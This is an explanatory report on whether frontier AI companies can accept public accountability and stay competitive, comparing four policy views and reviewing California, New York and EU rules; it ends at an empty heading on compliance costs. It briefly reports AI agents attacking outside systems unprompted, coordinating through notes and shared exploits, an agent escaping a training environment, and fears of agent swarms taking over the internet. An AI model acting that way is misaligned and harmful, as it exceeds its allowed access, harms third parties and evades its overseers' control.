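# Can frontier AI companies accept public accountability and stay competitive?

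## What competitiveness and accountability mean for a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI are also in this group, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow closely. The group is small because entry is expensive. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

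Leaders of several frontier AI companies say they want outside oversight and slower development. But according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), their proposals depend on rivals acting together and, to some extent, on government. That leaves open whether a company can accept safety obligations and outside scrutiny and still stay competitive.

### What the companies compete for

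A company's competitive position is its standing against rivals in model capability, revenue, access to capital and ability to hire. These reinforce one another, since a better model attracts customers, and money from customers and investors pays for the computing power and researchers needed to build the next model.

Leads in capability are short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei puts their lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to the newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

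Frontier AI companies behave as if investment goes to whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, described an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, with two profitable quarters behind it and a stock market listing ahead. Anthropic listed in November. ABC News reported that OpenAI was holding off on its own listing in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Companies also lose senior staff. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with three other senior researchers to found a startup.

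Competition of this kind can lead to a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety because each fears losing ground to the others. Amodei calls the opposite a race to the top, in which competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes rivals to match one company's safer practices. Amodei (2026) gives an example from recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

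### A ladder of obligations

A safety obligation is anything a company must do or avoid doing to reduce risk, whether a law, a contract or its own promise requires it. Some obligations take a few weeks of paperwork and others could make a company lose its lead, so it helps to rank them in four levels.

Disclosure is the lightest form of accountability. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if it finds them.

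On 5 May 2026, according to the consultancy EY, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers that gave it access to their models for testing before release. Anthropic has since gone further by giving outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access to the company similar to an employee's.

A government power to block releases would take the final decision away from the company, which testing alone does not do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed giving the US government this power over models that present unacceptable risks, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. Something like it first appeared that same month, without a new statute, when OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's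 request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". But a White House official denied that the administration approves releases, in a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

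The most demanding form of accountability is pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has adopted a small version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

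The rungs of the ladder affect different parts of a company's competitive position. Disclosure takes staff time and reduces secrecy. Testing and blocking could delay a release and the revenue from it. A speed limit directly affects the company's capability lead, so a company might willingly accept disclosure but fight a speed limit.

### Who can let the company off

How demanding an obligation is is a poor guide to how binding it is. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve its alignment. This was a major step, and Lotz quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", but Anthropic chose it and could have cancelled it. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Senate Bill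 53 requires much less, but no company can repeal it.

In this report, public accountability means duties, owed to bodies the company does not control, to disclose information, allow outside checks and answer for failures. A promise that the company can revise on its own does not meet this definition, even if it is sincere. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' safety frameworks. Eight set conditions under which the company would halt development, but all twelve provide for their own updating. Updates are reasonable because knowledge of the risks changes and a fixed policy would soon be wrong, but they also allow a company under pressure to rewrite a halt condition it is about to meet.

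Many arrangements fall in between. Senate Bill 53 binds a company to a framework that the company drafts. Embedded evaluators are outsiders, but Anthropic let them in under a unilateral commitment, which binds one company whatever its rivals do. A commitment is collective when rivals make a promise together or a law imposes the same duty on all of them. Collective commitments also vary in how firmly they bind. The one that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 was only "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

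The federal review of new models is the hardest case to classify. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing. The administration has kept the detailed framework private, so companies may be accountable to the government, but the public cannot judge how well they are meeting that obligation.

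### Three claims that sound like one

People who say that safety and competitiveness are compatible may mean any of three things:

- The solo claim: a company that accepts obligations alone loses nothing.
- The shared claim: a company loses nothing relative to its rivals if the same obligations bind them too.
- The outsider claim: the companies under the obligations, taken as a group, lose nothing to companies outside them.

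These claims are easy to confuse. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The part about commercial advantage is mostly the shared claim, but the part about the American lead is an outsider claim. It needs separate evidence because an agreement among American companies does not by itself slow a Chinese one.

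A testing period before release shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose company A finishes a model on day 0. Its nearest rival, B, will finish an equally good one on day 60, and company C, which no rule covers, will do so on day 180. These intervals fit Amodei's figures for the gaps between American companies and for their lead over China. Now add a 30-day test, the longest review the executive order provides for, and assume customers care only about who has the best model first.

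| Who waits 30 days | A releases | B releases | C releases | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 180 | 60 days | 180 days |
| A alone | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 180 | 30 days | 150 days |
| A and B | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | 60 days | 150 days |

If A waits alone, it loses half its lead over B, so the solo claim is false. If both wait, A's lead over B returns to 60 days and the shared claim is true. The outsider claim is still false, because C gains 30 days on both of them. The shared claim is modest, since it holds even though A and B each lose a month of sales.

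The table also assumes that A's engineers can work on the next model while testers review the current one. They might not be able to, because Nolan reports that the federal framework may limit employees' access to a model during the review. In the extreme case, where work on the next model stops for the full 30 days, the delay grows with every generation. After six generations, C would have caught up with A, while A's lead over B would still be 60 days.

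Real rules are more complicated than this, which matters for both collective claims. A rule that makes every company wait equally long still burdens some more than others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, and a startup does not. This is why people worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape rules to serve their own interests, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

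Some fear that a rule will cause leakage, in which business or development moves from companies bound by the rule to companies that are not. The federal framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Nolan reports the view that this could help companies trying to catch up. Others in the industry fear that customers will instead move towards closed models that the government has approved. We can therefore calculate how many days C gains, but only guess whether it gains customers.

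The argument over the length of the review suggests that companies understand the difference between these claims. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) records that a draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, that some industry officials pushed for 14, and that the signed version set 30. If companies cared only about their position against rivals bound by the same rule, 14 days and 90 would make little difference to them. Presumably they were worried about lost sales, companies outside the rule, or a rival declining to take part in a voluntary scheme. On the numbers above, a company that was alone in waiting 90 days would release a month after its nearest rival.

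### How the question became urgent in 2026

For most of the years before 2026, the American debate was about disclosure. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model so capable at cyberattacks that the company said it was too dangerous for public release and offered it only to selected partners. The model helped inspire a draft executive order on AI safety (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Trump backed away from that draft and then signed the weaker June version, which was still a marked change for an administration that had taken a hands-off approach to the industry. Over the summer the federal government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

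During security tests of an unreleased OpenAI model, a group of AI agents attacked outside systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents that were struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also breached other companies' systems during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute had deliberately given those models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety filters, so the count is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, Nolan reports that researchers do not fully understand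 why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

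By then the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. The plans differed mainly over who should have final authority. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman and Musk had publicly agreed that development needed to slow down. The White House preferred self-regulation and got its moral commitment at the end of the month. On 30 November Amodei asked for a federal law that would cover every rung of the ladder, including a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. As far as Parekh could tell, no head of a frontier company had proposed this before.

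## Four views on whether a company can have both

OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei asked for a federal law. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

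Two rivals now want rules that would bind them both. Amodei, though, thinks a company can achieve a lot before such rules exist. The Trump administration has argued since early 2025 that heavy regulation would help China, and some critics don't want the leading companies to shape the rules at all.

This section sets out four views as their holders might argue them, each as a list of premises leading to a conclusion. The premise marked "crux" is the one the view depends on most. Some people and companies don't fit a single view. Amodei holds parts of two, and OpenAI has changed its emphasis since 2025.

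### The race-to-the-top view: a careful company can win by itself

Amodei began working on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and came to believe that the size of those risks depends on the choices of AI's builders. On this view, a company that made better choices could reduce the danger from its own models and perhaps from everyone else's. In the September essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic aims to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies start to compete on safety.

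The November essay explains how one company's caution could spread. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once the company publishes them, and the public can oversee the industry better once it has seen detailed analyses of the risks. The essay's most distinctive argument is that market pressure can also spread caution, without a law or an agreement between companies. Its main example is hiring. If candidates tell a company they turned it down because they preferred a rival's safety practice, the company has a reason to adopt that practice before making its next offer. Once it does, the practice no longer puts the rival at a disadvantage.

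Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralised. He also grants that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

The argument can be put like this:

1. Frontier AI companies compete for the same researchers, customers and public reputation.
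2. Some of those researchers and customers prefer a company with safer practices and will act on that preference.
3. What a careful company gains from them is enough to keep it at or near the front, despite what its caution costs. (Crux)
4. Rivals copy its practices so as not to lose the same people.
5. Therefore, a company can accept safety obligations alone, stay competitive and make the whole industry safer.

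The argument depends most on the third premise, because a company that falls far behind has less influence on the others. Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company and less powerfully for one that is behind. By his account, Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to stay true to its mission. His position therefore requires only that a company can withstand its losses, which is a weaker claim than the solo claim from the previous section, that a company acting alone loses nothing.

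Amodei also admits a tension in the strategy. A company has more influence when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. He doesn't explain how, but presumably rivals respond to a better model by spending more and releasing their own sooner. In that case the race to the top could work as described and still leave people less safe. If every company copied Anthropic's testing methods but also finished its next model three months earlier, each would test better but have less time to fix the problems it found.

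This tension limits what a company can spread by example. It can publish its risk reports and stay in front, so rivals may feel pressure to publish theirs. But a company that slows down for long enough will lose the lead that gave rivals a reason to follow it. This is probably why only the first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, admitting embedded evaluators, is one Anthropic would take alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and in the third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei therefore holds the race-to-the-top view on safety practices but has moved to the view that rivals must act together on speed.

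Some people outside Anthropic also think that investing in safety is good for business. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that the companies were all "massively underinvesting" in safety and alignment, and that each would benefit from moving resources there. In this view, somewhat slower progress in raw capabilities would be fine, because more people would adopt AI and sales would rise.

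Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a similar argument for the United States as a whole. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he wrote that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to use it. But trust in AI doesn't necessarily benefit the company that earned it. A hospital that comes to trust AI because of one company's precautions may buy a cheaper model from another. Lehane therefore reaches a different conclusion from Amodei and argues for national rules.

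### The shared-rules view: companies can accept strong obligations if their rivals must too

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

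The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi thought this was a large part of why the statement succeeded, since people could sign it whether they believed a slowdown was urgent, premature or only possibly necessary one day.

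*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list, had 1,134 names on 28 July. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and 267 people signed anonymously. The total soon reached 1,224. According to a tally that thezvi reprinted, based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Only a small minority of staff signed, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The most obvious absence was xAI, by then part of SpaceX, which matters because the plan depends on every rival taking part.

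Several signatories explained why their employers could not solve the problem. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. A colleague who signs as viemccoy said the signatories were asking the government for something the companies could not do on their own. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, supported a coordinated slowdown but expected it to be difficult, partly because of antitrust law.

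Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone risks losing its position, and one that keeps going while its rivals slow down gains on them. So both keep going, even if both would prefer that everyone slowed down. If this describes the industry correctly, appeals to conscience will achieve little, and somebody has to change what each company can expect the others to do.

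Two weeks before the statement, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a way of doing that in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He described the industry as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress was outpacing scientific understanding. He thinks that people can solve the technical problems with enough time, but that the race leaves them too little.

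Hassabis proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and the federal government oversees. Companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

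Making the tests a condition of entering the American market would protect a cautious company, because no rival could get ahead in that market by skipping them. Hassabis would apply them to all frontier models, open-weight or closed, from any country, but would exempt startups and academics whose models are well short of the frontier. Axios reported praise from his rivals Altman and Elon Musk, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent". Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) also listed the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box as supporters.

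Altman would begin with an international body instead. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". They wanted an international organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary. Altman developed the idea in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give AI technology to the countries and companies that follow the rules. It would also protect the companies from commercial pressures that can lead to "unsafe racing". His models for the forum include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were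 building up their nuclear arsenals.

Hassabis would use access to American customers to persuade reluctant companies, and Altman would also use access to American technology. Neither approach would have much influence on a developer that could do without both.

Here is the argument that they and the signatories share:

1. A company that accepts a strong obligation alone, such as a long delay or a limit on speed, loses ground to its rivals.
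2. Competitive pressure will stop companies from accepting such losses for long, even when their leaders think the obligation is wise.
3. If the same obligation binds all close rivals, their positions relative to one another stay roughly the same.
4. Some authority can bring all the close rivals under the obligation and check that they are keeping to it. (Crux)
5. Therefore, companies can accept strong obligations and stay competitive, provided that the obligations are shared.

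OpenAI cites its own experience in support of the first premise. In its November proposal, the company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and had done so "at a real competitive cost". The second premise is about whether a company can keep holding back for months while its rivals carry on. This is different from stopping alone in an emergency, which companies sometimes do and which Lehane says OpenAI will do again if it can't make a system safe enough.

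The fourth premise matters most because the companies could still be stuck even if the first three are true. The signatories asked for tools to deliberately pace the whole frontier because, they wrote, the world lacks them. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question in Altman's plan, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant. Constantin noted similar gaps in OpenAI's November proposal, which doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

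### The national-lead view: oversight costs the lead

While both views above treat the race among companies as the main problem, the Trump administration focused on the race between countries. In January 2025 the president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and made American "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, said AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

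Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this view at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and complained about what it cost American companies to comply with European rules. He added that some safety concerns still mattered, but he thought governments had given caution too much priority over what they could gain from the technology.

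Some leading companies were making similar arguments at the time. In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's request for advice on the Action Plan by writing that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had shown the American lead to be narrow and shrinking. It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a growing number of state laws, arguing that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome ones. Google wrote in its response that policymakers had focused too much on the risks of AI and often ignored how bad regulation affects innovation and national competitiveness. It also warned that broad disclosure rules could expose trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic differed from both in asking the government to develop its own ability to test models for national security risks, but it also stressed competition with China and wanted tighter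 export controls on chips.

Holders of this view can also argue that AI changes so quickly that the officials who write a rule may not know which dangers will matter by the time it takes effect. Amodei made this point in June 2026, while arguing for stricter regulation. He wrote that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that a safety law drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work while missing the most important risks. For that reason, Anthropic had asked only for transparency in those years. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, but someone who thinks they are still unclear could use the same reasoning to argue against them.

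Put together, the case is:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, and the United States must not let China have it.
2. The American lead is short, so even modest delays matter.
3. Safety obligations slow American companies enough to use up a large part of that lead. (Crux)
4. China will not hold its own companies back to match.
5. Governments don't yet understand the risks well enough to write rules whose benefits would justify the lost time.
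6. Therefore, the United States should keep obligations light and mostly voluntary.

Many people who reject the conclusion accept much of this. In the November essay, Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and gives this as a reason not to stop development. He also wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks an understanding with China on safety. He mainly disagrees with the third premise, because he thinks American companies have enough of a lead to slow down somewhat and still keep it.

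The third premise is much more plausible for pacing than for disclosure, because disclosure alone could hardly use up a lead of several months. Vance's word "excessive" allows for this distinction, though he didn't say what he would count as excessive.

Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt people who have never used the technology. It also reported that American companies and policymakers feared that if the US slowed down alone, it would lose its lead to China, whose open-weight models were closing the gap.

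The national-lead view has lost some support among those who held it in 2025. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 administration officials still publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, but privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. The companies have moved further. In September, eighteen months after OpenAI had warned about burdensome state laws, Lehane endorsed four California bills and called for mandatory national requirements. "Strong safeguards are not a concession against innovation", he wrote, explaining that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan at the White House, later joined OpenAI and signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. None of this refutes the argument about China. When he signed, Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown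 would be necessary, but that the country needed a plan for one.

### The public-authority view: public bodies should set the limits, even where companies lose

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined G7 leaders for lunch at their June 2026 meeting in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman sat next to President Trump and was the first chief executive to speak. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries and businesses in the room were converging on the idea of a common forum. Supporters of shared rules saw this as progress, while others saw companies helping to design their own supervision.

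Critics make two complaints about this. One is regulatory capture, and the other is that safety rules shouldn't be judged by whether a company can stay competitive. People often make both complaints together, but either could be right without the other.

The charge of capture runs as follows:

1. The leading companies know more about frontier AI than anyone else and have easy access to the officials who would regulate it.
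2. Rules written with them will therefore reflect their interests, either by asking little of them or by asking more than smaller rivals can manage.
3. A body that does not depend on those companies could write rules that protect the public better. (Crux)
4. Therefore, the leading companies should not write the rules or control the body that does.

This charge can be persuasive when what a company says differs from what its leaders pay for. In April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas for the age of superintelligence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought they improved on earlier documents and liked the suggestions about auditing and incident reporting. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the involvement of OpenAI's executives in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies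 for policies friendly to the AI industry. Lehane reportedly helped drive the effort, and Brockman was a major donor.

Hassabis's standards body shows why the problem is hard to avoid. The industry would provide most of its money, because the body would need expensive computing power and salaries high enough to attract excellent researchers. It would also consult the companies when it wrote its first tests. To address some of the objections, Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and he wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests so that companies can't prepare their models for them. Whether that is enough depends on the third premise. If nobody outside the industry can test a frontier model properly, a body that doesn't rely on the companies may not have the expertise to do its job.

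Many people who worry about capture would keep the companies involved but reduce their control. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the companies' offer only if government and civil society help set the standards and somebody can enforce them. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall granted that Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but called for a global agency instead because she thought the technology was too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

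The charge of capture can be used to argue for less regulation or for more. In Paris, Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He took this as a reason to regulate less. Hall begins from a similar suspicion of powerful companies and concludes that the world needs a public agency. They disagree about whether to trust a government, or a group of governments, to do the job better.

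The claim that competitiveness is the wrong test needs no suspicion of anyone's motives:

1. Frontier AI could seriously harm people who have no stake in the companies and never agreed to the risk.
2. When an activity threatens outsiders in this way, the size of the danger should determine its limits, whatever the people who profit from it can afford.
3. Public bodies can judge the danger well enough, and act on their judgement fairly enough, to set those limits. (Crux)
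4. Therefore, public bodies should set the limits, even where companies lose money or position as a result.

When Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the "Pacing the Frontier" statement for its mild language, he made a comparison that helps explain the second premise. By his account, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Nobody would first ask whether the bridge's operator would lose its lead over a competitor. Soares's probabilities are contested, and thezvi found some of his other criticisms of the statement too harsh. But the comparison would hold even if the probabilities were far lower, because the authorities would close a bridge over a much smaller risk.

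In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave personal advice in a piece called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument for a race to the top, which relies on researchers who care about safety choosing between frontier companies on that basis. If those researchers left the frontier companies altogether, as Bengio advises, the companies would have less reason to compete for them.

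A policy can satisfy one of the two complaints without satisfying the other. A regulator that owes nothing to any company might still decline to impose a limit because the limit would make American companies lose their lead. Someone worried only about capture would not object, but someone who thinks competitiveness is the wrong test would object strongly. Conversely, OpenAI might draft a rule so strict that the company lost money. That rule would satisfy the second critic, but the first would still want to know why OpenAI was writing it.

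Company leaders accept some of this in principle. Hassabis writes that the larger questions about AI's place in society "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", and OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Lehane says that frontier companies now largely set their own rules, and that democratic standards would reduce their power. He wants those standards to apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier, to avoid entrenching the incumbents. These statements leave open whether a public body could impose a limit that the companies opposed and that would leave them worse off.

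A government that could block any model for any reason might use that power to reward its friends, and the public would then be no better protected than under rules the companies had written. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block dangerous models, but in his June essay he proposes limiting the power to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

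### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, and evidence cannot settle whether a company's competitive position should be weighed against a risk to the public. But much of it is about facts. The table lists what would have to be true for each view to be right, which is sometimes more definite than anything the view's supporters have said.

| Question | Race to the top | Shared rules | National lead | Public authority |
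|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a strong obligation cost a company that accepts it alone? | Little enough to recover | Too much to bear for long | Too much, and the country loses as well | Perhaps a lot, but this doesn't decide the matter |
| Do staff, customers and investors reward safer companies? | Yes, enough to keep them near the front | Not enough to pay for slowing down | Not enough to make up for lost time | Not reliably enough to replace public limits |
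| Do companies keep costly promises when rivals are gaining on them? | Yes, if the promise also brings them an advantage | Not for long, unless rivals are bound too | No, so promises should be light | Not reliably, so someone else must enforce them |
| Can outsiders check whether every close rival is complying? | It helps, but the first company need not wait for it | Yes, or they can develop the means in time | Not in China | Yes, given enough access and expertise |
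| Would developers outside the rules catch up? | Not because of the practices one company adopts | Not if the rules reach all the close rivals | Yes, and China would gain the most | Perhaps, but the danger may justify limits anyway |
| Do rules made with the leading companies mainly protect those companies? | Not if they follow practices that already work | Not if they cover only the frontier | Often, which is a reason to have fewer rules | Often, which is a reason for others to write them |
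| Can public bodies judge the risks of frontier AI well enough to set limits? | Yes, with help from companies that share what they know | Yes, with technical help from the industry | Not yet | Yes, without depending on the companies |

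## What safety obligations cost in money, time and product quality

The four views depend on very different guesses about how much an obligation disadvantages a company that accepts it alone. The company has to spend money on staff, lawyers and outside experts. A safeguard can also affect the product by making a model more expensive to run or making it refuse a reasonable request. Meeting the obligation also takes time, and in an industry where leads last a few months, a company may mind losing a month more than losing several million dollars.

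### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its stricter requirements apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a capability is dangerous, use outside assessors, protect their model weights, and handle risks from models that only their own staff use.

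The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a serious incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

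Two provisions make disclosure cheaper than it sounds. A company can put the required information in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. It can also redact trade secrets if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. This partly addresses Google's concern about exposing secrets to rivals.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and Morrison Foerster expects the changes to make it easier to comply in both states (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Much of the final text matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). But New York allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It also requires large developers to file a statement of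 who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state opened registration in November and announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction required this at the time. Large developers need an audit of their compliance every year (KPMG, 2026). A published safety framework is still central in all three states, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around that approach. A company that has written a framework for California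 has done much of the work for the other two states.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

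Penalties differ far more across jurisdictions than duties do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum is $300 million.

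### What compliance costs in money

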